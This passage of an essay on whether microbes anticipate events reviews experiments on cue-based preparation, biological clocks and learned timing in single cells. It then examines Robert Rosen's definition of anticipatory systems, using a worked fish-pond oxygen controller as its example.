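So selection can favour preparing for an event that usually does not happen, if being unprepared is harmful enough. A cell's preparation therefore does not show that its surroundings made the event likely. When *p* is zero, as for the bacteria that were exposed to lactose but never maltose, preparation is only a disadvantage and selection should remove it.

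Mitchell tested a more detailed version of this calculation, in which protein builds up gradually. He used a chemical to switch on the lactose genes of *E. coli* up to half an hour before adding lactose. Separate experiments had already supplied values for the disadvantages and benefits, so he had no free parameters to adjust, and the predicted population sizes matched the measured ones well. He did have to include an extra disadvantage, which is that cells already full of the protein that imports lactose take in the sugar too fast at first, and this weakens the voltage across their membranes.

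Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, measured how preparing early for the loss of glucose affects growth in wild yeast. Yeast prefers glucose to galactose. Some of the wild strains switched on their galactose genes up to four hours before the glucose ran out, although textbooks describe yeast as waiting until it has gone. The researchers grew one early strain together with a late one. Just before the glucose ran out, the early strain grew more slowly by 0.17 doublings an hour. Afterwards, while the late strain was still switching over, the early strain grew faster by 0.38 doublings an hour, so each hour of faster growth made up for more than two hours of slower growth. Which strain does better therefore depends on how long each phase lasts, and this may be why both kinds exist.

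### New pairings in the laboratory

If selection builds these responses, experimenters should be able to produce new ones. Mitchell tried to do this by exposing *E. coli* to maltose and then to either heat or lactose, for 113 cycles over nearly four months, but found no sign that maltose had become a cue for what followed. The bacteria exposed to heat became better at surviving it, but the improvement was the same with or without maltose beforehand. Permanent protection also helps bacteria survive heat, and mutations that provide it may arise more easily than mutations that make maltose a cue.

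*Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports that yeast evolved within 50 to 150 generations to use caffeine as a cue for a poison, 5-FOA, so that exposure to caffeine beforehand improved their survival. *Autophagy as a Mechanism for Adaptive Prediction-Mediated Emergence of Drug Resistance* (Nivedita, Aitchison and Baliga, 2021) describes the method. The poison harms yeast only after one of the cell's own enzymes converts it into another substance. A cell can permanently escape this harm by losing the enzyme, but then it cannot make uracil, which it needs for growth. Every ten generations, the yeast received a dose of caffeine that did not affect their growth, then enough 5-FOA to kill about 80% of the cells, and then went through a period without uracil, which weeded out cells that had lost the enzyme.

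Nivedita and colleagues traced this to autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. Caffeine triggered autophagy in the evolved lines but not in their ancestors. Autophagy is associated with slower growth, which probably made 5-FOA less harmful. In nearly every line, however, these cells were eventually replaced by cells with other mutations that resisted 5-FOA whether or not caffeine came first. Responding to a cue is an advantage only while constant protection is unavailable or reduces fitness more.

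Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, produced a new pairing in bacteria. Based on their cost-benefit model, they expected anticipation to be most likely to evolve if being unprepared was very harmful, so they chose a poison as the second condition. Every twelve hours, they switched three lines of *E. coli* between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, which causes oxidative stress. They exposed other lines to only rhamnose or only paraquat.

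Mahilkar and colleagues counted the result as anticipation only if earlier exposure to rhamnose sped up growth in paraquat, and only if this happened solely in the lines that had evolved with both substances. No line showed the effect after 300 generations. Two of the three lines showed it after 600, and all three did after about 850, though to different degrees. In these lines, rhamnose alone partly switched on *soxS*, a gene that helps control the defence against oxidative stress. It did not do so in the ancestor or in the lines that had evolved with only one of the substances.

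This is clearer evidence than the loss of the maltose response because the control lines evolved for just as long without the pairing. How rhamnose came to affect *soxS* remains unknown. The researchers found no mutations in the genes that normally control the responses to rhamnose and paraquat. They found some in genes that influence activity across much of the genome, and they suspect these mutations are responsible.

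### A wider check in the gut

A researcher who studies only one pair of conditions may have picked a pair that happens to fit. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, tested many pairs. They chose six sugars and a fatty acid whose amounts vary along the gut, and used published measurements to determine which a passing bacterium would meet first. When one came before another, they predicted how the first would affect the genes for using the second. Measured gene activity matched 67% of these predictions. For substances most common in the same part of the gut, 15 of 18 predictions were right (83%).

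The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches chance would produce. The map of the gut was also rough, because there were few studies to draw on and the researchers had to use enzyme levels in place of concentrations for some substances.

Galactose turns down the maltose genes in *E. coli*. The opposite would be expected if the bacterium anticipated maltose, because galactose is most common near the start of the gut and maltose near the end. Rai and colleagues used a chemical to cause random mutations, screened 455 colonies, and found mutants in which galactose switched the maltose genes on. Repairing single mutations in three of these restored the original response, so this regulation can change fairly easily. But the mutants were 12 to 20% less fit than their parent strain. Rai and colleagues conclude that making the maltose proteins early does more harm than good, which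 would explain why *E. coli* does not do it.

That may be right, though the disadvantage was about the same whether maltose arrived with galactose or an hour later. The chemical would also have caused mutations elsewhere in the genome, some of which could have slowed the bacteria.

Rai and colleagues' map also conflicts with the earlier work. Galactose does not prepare *E. coli* for maltose, which Mitchell took as a sign that the bacteria had adapted to lactose in particular. But on the map, galactose comes before maltose too, so the missing response is a failed prediction. If a missing response can always be explained by saying that it would have reduced fitness more than it helped, no observation could count against the theory. Independent measurements of how much a response helps and harms fitness, like those of Wang and colleagues in yeast, solve this problem.

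### Learning by a lineage and by a cell

Yitzhak Pilpel, who supervised Mitchell's research, compares these microbes with Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell that came before food. He says in the Weizmann Institute's *Exploring the Physical World* that in the microbes, "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar."

A dog, however, hears the bell before many meals and changes its own behaviour. In the experiment with rhamnose and paraquat, the bacteria went through six or seven generations in each substance before the next change, so no cell lived long enough to meet the pairing twice. Instead, the make-up of the population changed from cycle to cycle. Cells with mutations that happened to link the two responses left more descendants, which had the link from birth. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance*, which concerns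 a similar response in *Candida albicans*, puts "learned" in quotation marks when it describes this process.

Single bacteria keep some traces of their own past. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) describes *E. coli* that spent 45 minutes short of phosphate and then an hour with plenty of it. When phosphate ran short again, they responded faster than cells without that experience, apparently because they still had extra copies of the proteins that detect the shortage. The earlier shortage speeds up the response to the same condition, but it does not turn one condition into a cue for another.

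A dog also stops salivating if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. But a bacterium of the wild strain would presumably keep switching on its maltose genes every time it met lactose, even if no maltose followed. This inflexibility does not prove that the bacterium has no model of the future, because the simulator that heats the house would also repeat its mistakes if its figure for heat loss were wrong and nobody corrected it. The test is whether the cell computes anything about the future between the cue and the response.

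The evidence from yeast suggests that it need not. Wang and colleagues grew their strains in a mixture with little glucose and plenty of galactose, and measured the activity of the galactose genes before the glucose had fallen appreciably. The strains with the most active genes in this mixture were largely the ones that turned them on earliest when glucose was running out (*R*² = 0.77). The cells were responding to the current sugars around them. In ordinary growth, this response comes early because glucose falls slowly enough for the genes to turn on before it is gone. By the definitions used here, this is reactive control that produces anticipation, much as in the threshold controller.

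Tagkopoulos and colleagues offer a more generous reading, proposing that the organisation of a microbe's regulatory network may largely be the physical form of a probabilistic model of its environment. Lyon similarly calls bacteria "dynamic predictors". A good argument for this view is that selection has adjusted the strength of many connections according to which conditions tend to occur together, so the network carries information about the habitat. Tagkopoulos and colleagues even suggest using a microbe's responses in the laboratory to infer the structure of the environment where it evolved.

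But carrying information about a habitat is a weak requirement, which the threshold controller's 0°C setting also meets. The cost-benefit calculation also suggests that the network may not represent probabilities at all. Suppose a cue is right half the time, preparing lowers fitness by 1, and being prepared raises it by 4 when the cue is right. The average gain is 1. A cue that is right only a quarter of the time gives the same average gain if being prepared raises fitness by 8. Selection would favour preparation equally in both cases, and the resulting response would not show which cue was more reliable, because it reflects only the combined effect of the probability and the fitness gains and losses.

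A cell with a probabilistic model in the fuller sense would store the chance of the event separately from the benefits and drawbacks of preparing for it, and could combine that chance with new ones. If making the maltose proteins suddenly used much more of the cell's resources, such a cell could stop preparing at once, even though lactose still predicted maltose equally well. A cell with a fixed rule would keep preparing, and the response would disappear only as its descendants evolved. Psychologists use revaluation tests to look for this immediate change in animals. None of these experiments on microbes included such a test, and a fixed rule in each cell, shaped by selection, is enough to explain their results.

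## Biological clocks and learned timing in single cells

A cell with a clock can prepare while nothing around it is changing, whereas a bacterium that uses lactose as a cue for maltose cannot prepare until the lactose arrives. Many organisms, including some bacteria, inherit a circadian clock, the set of chemical reactions that produces their daily rhythms. Some researchers also think that a single cell can learn a new rhythm during its own lifetime, which would be learning by an individual rather than a lineage, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for inherited clocks.

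### How a clock stands in for the day

Suppose a cell's clock has a 25-hour cycle, dawn resets it to zero, and the cell starts preparing for daylight at hour 22. On ordinary days, the cell starts preparing two hours before dawn, and dawn then resets the clock before it can fall behind.

Now suppose an experimenter keeps the cell in the dark. The clock reaches hour 22 at 22, 47 and 72 hours after the last dawn, while the sun outside rises at 24, 48 and 72 hours. The cell therefore prepares two hours before sunrise on the first day, one hour before on the second, and at sunrise on the third. The clock can run on its own, but it stays accurate only if the environment corrects it. Biologists call this correction entrainment.

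Such a clock is an internal model in the same modest sense as a wristwatch. But a fixed rule can link its phase (its position in the cycle) to action, as in the heating timer.

A simpler hourglass timer could also start at dawn, trigger preparation 22 hours later, and then stop until another dawn restarted it. On ordinary days it would behave just like the clock, so experimenters distinguish the two by withholding the outside event. *Circadian Clocks for All Meal-Times* describes 15 rats that received two meals a day at fixed times and became active before each. After 37 hours without food, they still became active before the first mealtime. A clock that keeps running explains this better than an hourglass that each meal restarts.

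### Bacteria that prepare for winter

Many plants and animals use day length to tell the season, an ability called photoperiodism. Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024), in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, looked for it in *Synechococcus elongatus*, a photosynthetic bacterium (cyanobacterium) that can divide every five or six hours. Three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, form the core of its circadian clock.

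The researchers grew the bacteria at 30°C for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, then put samples on ice and counted the survivors. About two to three times as many bacteria survived after short days, with 8 hours of light, as after days with 12 or 16. Before they were chilled, the short-day bacteria had also changed the fats in their membranes in a way that keeps membranes fluid in the cold.

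Jabbur and colleagues repeated the experiment at half and at double the usual brightness to test whether short days protected the photosynthetic cells simply by giving them less light. Dimmer light improved survival, but short days improved it further at every brightness.

One short day had no effect on survival, and the full response took at least four short days. The bacteria divided about every 30 hours, so four days spanned about 3.2 generations, and the effect of the earlier days must have persisted through several cell divisions. In nature, days shorten one to two months before temperatures fall. A month is 24 generations at this rate, so the cells that face the winter are distant descendants of those that first responded to shorter days.

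After 24 hours of constant light or constant darkness, the differences in survival were no longer statistically significant. The bacteria seem to need continued short days to stay prepared.

A cell cannot sense the length of a day at any one moment, but a clock lets it compare when the light comes and goes. The link between short days and cold looks like an evolved pairing of cues, like the one between lactose and maltose. The clock models the day, but these results can be explained without any part of the cell modeling the year.

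### What deleting the clock shows

Jabbur and colleagues also deleted the genes for all three Kai proteins (*kaiABC*). Day length then made no difference to survival on ice. Deleting *kaiA* alone, or any of several genes that work with the clock, had the same result.

The experimenters deleted the clock genes and kept the light the same, which provides mechanistic evidence that the response to day length depends on those genes. A deletion can mislead if it merely makes cells sick, but a day at 20°C still helped the clockless bacteria survive the ice, as did dimmer light. This is good evidence that sickness doesn't explain the lost response to day length.

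The clockless bacteria still responded to day length in some ways, however. After eight days, 708 genes differed in activity between short and long days in normal bacteria, and 384 still did in the clockless ones. Some of the cell's adjustment to short days is therefore a direct reaction to light and darkness.

The deletion also does not show whether the cell measures day length with an oscillator or an hourglass, since the Kai proteins could be part of either. Jabbur and colleagues suggest that the earliest such timer may have been an hourglass. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving bacteria 8 hours of light followed by nights of 16, 28, 40 or 52 hours. An hourglass that measures darkness would register all four nights as long, so all four groups should become resistant to cold. A 24-hour oscillator would be at the same phase at each dawn only when light and darkness add up to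 24 or 48 hours, so resistance should be high after nights of 16 and 40 hours and lower after the other two.

### A slime mould that slows on time

A circadian clock has a built-in period of about a day. It is harder to explain how a cell could follow a rhythm that its ancestors probably never encountered. *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (Saigusa, Tero and colleagues, 2008) reported such behaviour in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei that crawls about a centimetre an hour.

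Researchers let pieces of slime mould crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air and measured their progress every ten minutes. Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the slime moulds slowed down. The air then stayed warm and humid, but many still slowed down when the next dry spell would have begun. When the dry spells had been an hour apart, 30% of the slime moulds slowed down at one of the omitted spells, 20% at two, 10% at three and 40% at none.

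Saigusa and colleagues tried intervals from 30 to 90 minutes, and at most of them about 40 to 50% of the slime moulds slowed on time. This is evidence against a simple after-effect, such as a slowdown that always comes an hour after dry air. They also found that, hours after the response had faded, a single dry spell was often followed by another slowdown about an hour later. But this happened only in slime moulds trained at 60-minute intervals, not at 40 or 80, so the researchers say it is unclear whether the organism can recall an interval.

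Their explanation is a mathematical model with many chemical oscillators of different, fixed periods. Each has a phase θ that runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again:

θ′ = ω + *k* × *H*(*t*) × sin(2πθ) + noise

Here θ′ is the rate at which the phase advances, ω is the oscillator's own frequency and *k* is the strength of the stimulus. *H*(*t*) is 1 during a dry spell and 0 otherwise. The sine is positive in the first half of the cycle and negative in the second, so dry air pushes every oscillator's phase towards ½. An oscillator speeds up crawling least at that phase and most when θ is 0.

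An oscillator with a period of about an hour is at nearly the same point in its cycle at each hourly dry spell, so the pushes add up. Most other oscillators are at a different point each time, so the pushes partly cancel. After three dry spells, the oscillators with periods near an hour are therefore in step. They reach the slow point together an hour later, and the slime mould slows down even though the air has not changed.

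The model also explains why the response fades. If three oscillators with periods of 55, 60 and 65 minutes were all at the slow point during the last dry spell, they return to it within 10 minutes of one another the first time, 20 the second and 30 the third, so the slowdown spreads out until it is undetectable. But groups of oscillators with the same period stay in step for longer. A new dry spell can bring these groups back together, and the slowdown returns.

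In this model the oscillators do not affect one another, and each keeps a fixed period. The dry spells synchronize clocks the slime mould already has, so it does not build a new one to match them. These oscillators carry on after the dry spells stop, whereas a follower in anticipating synchronization runs ahead of a signal it is still receiving.

Saigusa and colleagues compared the trained slime moulds with 39 others that had not had the regular dry spells. They report no group that had three dry spells at irregular times, so it is hard to be sure how much of the slowing depended on the rhythm and how much on three recent bouts of stress.

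### Four flashes of blue light

*Amoeba proteus* is smaller and faster than the slime mould and has no obvious rhythm of contraction. It moves by streaming its contents forward, and the streaming slows when bright light comes on. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the streaming would also slow when light was due.

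They filmed 21 cells, one at a time, under infrared light. After three minutes undisturbed, each cell received four pulses of blue light lasting 10 or 20 seconds, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between them. The cell then stayed in the dark through the times when the next three pulses would have come. The researchers tracked crystals inside the cell to compare its streaming speed in the 20 seconds before, during and after each real or omitted pulse.

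Real pulses cut the median speed by 59 to 68%. At the first omitted pulse, the median fell by 30%, from 23.3 to 16.2 micrometres a second (*p* < 0.001). It did not change significantly at the second or third omitted pulse.

Mueller and colleagues also counted how many individual cells slowed by more than 20%. They report that 90% did so at the first omitted pulse and that 29% did so at all three, and conclude that about a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes. The counts in their own data make this conclusion doubtful:

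| Period | Cells that slowed by more than 20% (of 21) |
|---|---|
| First undisturbed period | 5 |
| Second undisturbed period | 8 |
| First omitted pulse | 19 |
| Second omitted pulse | 8 |
| Third omitted pulse | 11 |

The same number of cells crossed the threshold in the second undisturbed period, before any light, as at the second omitted pulse. Twelve of the 21 cells crossed it at least once before the first flash, including four of the six that slowed at all three omitted pulses.

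One problem is that the threshold compares a minimum with a median. For each cell, Mueller and colleagues took the speed during the slowest three seconds or so of the omitted pulse and divided it by the median speed in the 20 seconds before. Suppose a cell's speed varies between 18 and 26 in both periods, with a median of 22. The calculation gives a drop of 18%, although nothing has changed. They chose a 20% threshold because ordinary fluctuations averaged 15.7%, but many fluctuations are larger than average.

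The result at the first omitted pulse does not depend on this threshold, because the group comparison used medians throughout. The researchers say that blinding was not possible, so whoever measured the streaming could have known when a pulse was due, and this could have biased the result. Two people's measurements of 29 short clips agreed well (a correlation of 0.875), but both people could have had the same expectation. Since the researchers filmed all the dark periods in the same infrared light, they could presumably have blinded the measurements by cutting the footage into clips and shuffling them.

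Mueller and colleagues gave each cell pulses at regular intervals, though the interval differed between cells. The numbers of cells they give for each length of darkness (5, 4, 8 and 4) add up to 21, which implies that each cell had a single length throughout. So although they call the intervals irregular, the experiment doesn't control for rhythm.

If each flash simply caused a second slowdown after a fixed delay, that delay should have matched the interval for some cells and missed it for others. But only two cells failed to slow at the first omitted pulse, so most of the cells with 60 seconds of darkness slowed on time, as did most of those with 100. An after-effect would have to be long and imprecisely timed to do this, and then it would be odd that the cells were faster just before and just after the omitted pulse. Some kind of timing seems a more likely explanation, at least for one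 cycle.

### Whether single cells learn

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, define learning broadly as a lasting, adaptive change in behaviour that comes from experience. They add that this definition could include maturation or a change in motivation, so researchers often also specify a mechanism. On one such account, an organism learns when it extracts information from experience and stores it for later use.

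The slime mould plausibly meets the storage requirement, because the time at which it slows depends on an interval it experienced earlier. It is less clear that the change is adaptive. Jabbur and colleagues counted survivors, but neither rhythm experiment tested whether slowing on time benefits a cell. The amoebae's response also did not last long, since as a group they showed it only once.

Gershman and colleagues mainly discuss a different kind of learning, in which one stimulus comes to stand for another, as with Pavlov's dogs. Much of their evidence comes from Beatrice Gelber, who in the 1950s repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats them. Afterwards, more of the cells clung to the wire even when it was clean. Cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase.

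The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that bacteria left in the water near the wire could have attracted the cells. Two later researchers found that the effect disappeared if they stirred the dish vigorously before the test, and took this as support for Jensen's objection. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring spreads the food, so that the wire no longer predicts it, and that animals also stop responding to a signal when this happens. That is possible, but leftover food near the wire would also explain the result, so the stirring experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

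A 1979 experiment had a better control. *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration paired with an electric shock but, according to Gershman and colleagues, did not learn when vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that what appears to be the same experiment did not rule out sensitisation, in which shocks make a cell react more strongly to everything. But shocks unrelated to the vibrations should also sensitise cells, so if Gershman and colleagues' description is right, this control addresses much of the concern.

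More recent work has not settled the matter. Gershman told Refractor that a new finding of associative learning in the pond organism *Stentor coeruleus* had surprised him, and called the earlier evidence from other single cells controversial. Even simple habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, can be hard to interpret. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes two groups that exposed slime moulds to salt repeatedly. One found that the moulds habituated to it, apparently by absorbing it, while the other found that they avoided it more.

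### Telling a learned interval from a resonating oscillator

At least three mechanisms could make a cell slow when a pulse is due. Each pulse might have a delayed after-effect. The pulses might set off an oscillator that already has its own period, much as well-timed pushes set a swing moving. Or the cell might store the interval between pulses and measure it out again after the last one. Suppose that pulses come every 100 seconds and that the cell, if it has an oscillator, has one with a period of 90:

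| Experiment | Delayed after-effect | Oscillator with a 90-second period | Stored interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pulses | One slowdown, at a fixed delay | Slowdowns after about 90, 180 and 270 seconds, growing weaker | A slowdown after 100 seconds, and after 200 and 300 if the timer restarts itself |
| Retrain the same cell with pulses every 150 seconds, then stop | One slowdown, at the same delay as before | Weak slowdowns, still about 90 seconds apart | A slowdown after 150 seconds |
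| Give the same number of pulses at irregular times, then stop | One slowdown, at the same delay as before | Weak slowdowns or none | No slowdown at a consistent time |

Leaving out one pulse does little to distinguish the three mechanisms, because all of them can produce a slowdown at about the right time. By the third omitted pulse, the oscillator would be 30 seconds ahead of the stored interval, longer than the 20-second periods that Mueller and colleagues compared. But their amoebae had stopped responding as a group by then, so the slowing they found is compatible with both an oscillator that dies away quickly and a stored interval that the cell measures out only once.

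Changing the period is more informative, particularly in the same cell. A single oscillator can follow only rhythms fairly close to its own. *Food Anticipatory Activity Behavior of Mice* notes that rats, which easily anticipate a daily meal, have failed to anticipate meals 18 to 23 hours apart. This kind of failure suggests that an organism relies on a clock with a limited range.

Irregularly spaced pulses can still fall on a regular beat. If the gaps are 100, 200, 100 and 300 seconds, every pulse falls on a 100-second beat. An oscillator with a period of 100 seconds would stay in step with the pulses, while a cell that stored intervals would have stored three different ones. *Learning about Time within the Spinal Cord II* used the same reasoning to distinguish an oscillator from an hourglass. The spinal cord could still pick up a regular rhythm of shocks when some were missing, but only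 if the remaining ones stayed on the beat. A control for rhythm would therefore need gaps with no common beat, such as 70, 115, 85 and 130 seconds.

Saigusa and colleagues' model makes it harder to separate learning from resonance because it has many oscillators. A few of them will fit any interval within some range, so the model could pass the period-change test as well as a system that stores the interval. The model also stores the interval in a sense, in the pattern of which oscillators are in step. By the broad definition, that would be learning if the response proved useful, and the distinction between learning and resonance would then depend partly on how the terms are defined.

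The mechanism is still an open empirical question, and answering it would take an intervention like the one Jabbur and colleagues made. Reid says that *Physarum* may use its own oscillations to time intervals, but that this is untested. Mueller and colleagues suspect rhythms in actin, the protein that drives an amoeba's movement, and plan to disturb it with drugs. The actin rhythm they cite, from another amoeba, responds most strongly to stimuli about 20 seconds apart, which is much closer together than their pulses. If a drug abolished the slowing, it would show that actin is necessary, which is unsurprising in a cell that uses actin to move. If a drug lengthened the oscillator's period by a tenth and the slowdown then came a tenth later, that would be good evidence that the oscillator sets the time.

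## Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system

Cues, fixed rules and oscillators can explain most of what microbes do ahead of time. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) argued that living things also use predictive models, which control much of biological behaviour, from the molecular level up. He made this argument in *Anticipatory Systems*, which he wrote in 1979 and published in 1985 (second edition, Rosen, 2012).

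Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and that can change its state now "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant". Strictly speaking, he wrote, an anticipatory system would be one whose present changes depend on future circumstances, and scientists exclude such systems because an effect cannot come before its cause. His definition avoids this problem because the system responds to a prediction, which exists in the present. His former student Aloisius Louie also stresses, in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (Louie, 2010), that anticipatory systems do not violate causality.

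### The parts of the scheme

Poli (2010), in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, describes Rosen's anticipatory system as three connected parts. *S* is an ordinary system that does not anticipate anything by itself. *M* is a model of *S* that runs faster than *S*. The effectors, *E*, are the means by which *M* can change *S* or its inputs. The effectors do nothing while *M*'s state corresponds to a desirable state of *S*. When it corresponds to an undesirable one, they act on *S* before *S* reaches that state.

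In symbols, let *x*(*t*) be the state of *S* at time *t*, and let *u*(*t*) be 1 if the effectors act and 0 if they do not. *S* changes according to some rule *F*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*))

The model has its own state, *z*, and its own rule, *G*. It starts from a description of the present state of *S*, written ε(*x*), and runs ahead:

*z*(0) = ε(*x*(*t*)), and then *z*(*k* + 1) = *G*(*z*(*k*))

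Each step of the model stands for one step of *S* but takes much less time. If the model looks *h* steps ahead, the rule for the effectors is

*u*(*t*) = 1 if any of *z*(1), …, *z*(*h*) is undesirable, and 0 otherwise

So far, *M* could be any fast process. What makes it a model of *S* is what Rosen called the modelling relation. Encoding (ε) turns a state of *S* into a state of *M*, as a thermometer turns warmth into a number. Decoding turns a state of *M* back into a claim about *S*. The two rules must also agree, so that waiting for *S* to change and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then running the model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, express this as an equation, which in the notation used here is

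ε(*F*(*x*, 0)) = *G*(ε(*x*))

### A fish pond at night

Fish ponds lose oxygen at night because algae stop producing it while everything in the water goes on using it. Suppose that a pond contains 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre at dusk and loses 0.5 an hour, that dawn is ten hours away, and that levels below 4 harm the fish. An air pump adds 0.3 an hour, which slows the fall but cannot stop it:

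next oxygen level = *x* − 0.5 + 0.3*u*

Every hour, a controller reads a pond's oxygen meter (encoding) and subtracts 0.5 for each hour left until dawn (running the model). It takes the result as the oxygen level the pond would reach by dawn without the pump (decoding), and runs the pump for the next hour if that level is below 4.

| Hours after dusk | Oxygen | Forecast for dawn without the pump | Pump |
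|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | On |
| 1 | 7.8 | 3.3 | On |
| 2 | 7.6 | 3.6 | On |
| 3 | 7.4 | 3.9 | On |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | Off |
| 10 (dawn) | 4.2 | | |

The pump then stays off, and the fish are safe. A reactive controller that waited for the meter to read 4 would start the pump eight hours after dusk, and the pond would be at 3.6 by dawn.

### How the scheme fails

Poli divides failures into bad models, bad effectors and side effects. The controller has a bad model if, for example, the night is warm and the pond loses 0.6 an hour, but the controller still subtracts 0.5. If it made a single forecast at dusk and ran the pump for four hours, the pond would end the night at 3.2. But because it takes a new reading every hour, it runs the pump for seven hours, and the pond ends the night at 4.1.

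New readings don't help if the encoding is wrong. A dirty meter that reads 1 too high would show 9 at dusk, so the controller would forecast 4 for dawn and leave the pump off. Every later reading would also be 1 too high, so the new readings wouldn't correct the forecast, and the pond would fall to 3 with the pump off all night.

New readings can also come too late. Suppose some algae die and the loss doubles to 1 an hour for the last four hours of the night. The controller restarts the pump only three hours before dawn, and the pond falls to 3.1. If the model had included the algae, the pump would have run all night and the pond would have finished at exactly 4. But if the pond lost 0.8 an hour all night, it would fall to 3 even with a perfect forecast and the pump running continuously, which would be a failure of the effectors.

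Side effects can occur even when the model and the effectors work perfectly. The model includes only oxygen, but the pump acts on the whole pond and might stir up mud or cool the water. Poli concludes that no general method can prevent side effects, though people may be able to diagnose them in particular kinds of system.

Rosen also expected a good model to become inaccurate over time, because it includes a fixed set of influences while the system it models is open to others. Soto-Astorga and Letelier describe the result as a global failure, in which no single component malfunctions. When the algae die, for example, the meter, the arithmetic and the pump all work as intended, but the model no longer matches the pond.

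### Organisms and machines

Rosen also claimed that an organism cannot be fully described as a machine, which he defined as a system whose models can all be run on a computer. He argued that organisms are different because they make the things that make them. A cell's enzymes build its parts, and the cell also builds the enzymes, whereas a factory usually buys its machine tools from elsewhere. Rosen concluded that no computable model could completely describe this closed loop of production. Soto-Astorga and Letelier acknowledge that other researchers dispute this result, but they think a more recent analysis of computability supports it. Rosen's daughter, Judith Rosen, argues in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory* that scientists should stop treating the machine as a model for every system, but can keep the reactive approach for some.

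Rosen's definition does not depend on any of this. The pond controller, like the simulator that heats the house, is an ordinary program, and it meets the definition without building any of its own parts. A game-playing program that Rovatsos describes also seems to qualify, because it judges a move by the estimated quality of the positions likely to follow. Rosen wrote that he was interested in model-based behaviour however the model arose. The definition could therefore be useful even if he was wrong about machines.

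Soto-Astorga and Letelier do not distinguish between the two claims. They describe large language models as reactive, partly because these models compute each state from earlier ones using fixed or gradually updated parameters. But the pond controller computes its forecast from the present reading in the same way. The next state of the pond and its model together depends only on their present state. If this made a system reactive, no system that respected causality could be anticipatory.

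They also argue that no computation can physically match events in the environment, because the same program can run on different hardware. But the controller's numbers match the pond's oxygen whichever computer produces them. Their remaining reason is that language models contain summaries of past data and no predictive model that runs ahead of events. Researchers can test this claim because it is about what happens inside the networks.

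### What the definition excludes

Louie's example of an anticipatory system in nature is a tree that sheds its leaves. In many trees, shortening days start this process well before the first hard frost. On a loose reading of the definition, the tree qualifies because its internal response to short days stands for the coming winter, occurs before winter does, and makes the leaves fall.

But the loose reading also admits almost everything else. When lactose switches on the maltose genes of *E. coli*, the active genes can represent maltose that is still hours away. Even an ordinary thermostat qualifies, simply because we can choose to interpret its closed switch as representing how cold the room would be in an hour without heating.

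One of Rosen's examples, forward activation, suggests this reading. In a chain of chemical reactions, a substance at the start speeds up an enzyme near the end, so the enzyme is already working faster when more material reaches it. Rosen treated the present amount of the first substance as a prediction of how much material would reach the enzyme later.

On a stricter, literal reading of the equations, the model would have to start from the present state of *S* and pass through states that match later states of *S*, for many starting points. The effectors would also have to respond to the result. The pond controller passes this test. Changing only the 0.5 in its model to 0.4 raises its forecast at dusk from 3 to 4, and the pump starts an hour later. The thermostat fails because nothing between its reading and its switch could correspond to a later temperature.

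For the tree and the bacterium, the answer depends on their chemistry. Many reactions take place between cue and response, but they form a forecast only if their stages correspond to stages of the season or of the journey through the gut. The known experimental results on *E. coli* can be explained without such a correspondence, and a fixed response to day length, perhaps adjusted for temperature, could explain the tree's behavior.

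In a preface to the second edition, Judith Rosen gives two reasons to think that plants use models. One is that people can fool them. Growers make poinsettias flower for Christmas by imitating the conditions that normally precede flowering. The other is that plants make mistakes in unfamiliar places. Many plants sold as annuals in western New York are perennials from milder climates, and they keep flowering until the first freeze kills them, while native plants start going dormant in August. Both examples show that plants respond to cues that can be misleading, but so does a motion-activated hall light, which a cat can turn on.

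Poli avoids the problem by accepting the loose reading. He holds that all anticipation uses models, and that weak and strong anticipation differ in whether the system is aware of its model. He thinks anticipation is the main feature distinguishing living systems from non-living ones, which he calls reactive. The pond controller is a counterexample, since it isn't alive but acts on a forecast. Poli also suggests that living systems have a second layer of organization that can change their rules of interaction. But an engineer could add such a layer to the controller by making it re-estimate the pond's hourly loss every morning.

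A model spread over a whole organism could still meet the strict reading. Soto-Astorga and Letelier point out that a model may be in one place or distributed, and nothing in the equations requires a single location. However, a model that predicts the organism itself must leave out some part of it, because nothing can run faster than itself. To test such a model, an experimenter would need to change its predictions without also changing the senses or the effectors, which may be very difficult when the same molecules do several jobs.

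### Chrisley's objections

Researchers often write Rosen's definition as

*x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *x*\*(*t* + 1))

where *x*\*(*t* + 1) is the system's own prediction of its next state. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, argues that this equation is too simple in several ways.

Rosen's definition gives each prediction only one date, the time being predicted. But a person may expect one thing of Christmas Day on 23 December and something different on 24 December. Chrisley therefore adds the time at which the system makes the prediction. Describing the pond controller requires both dates, because at dusk it predicts 3.0 for dawn, and an hour later it predicts 3.3 for the same dawn.

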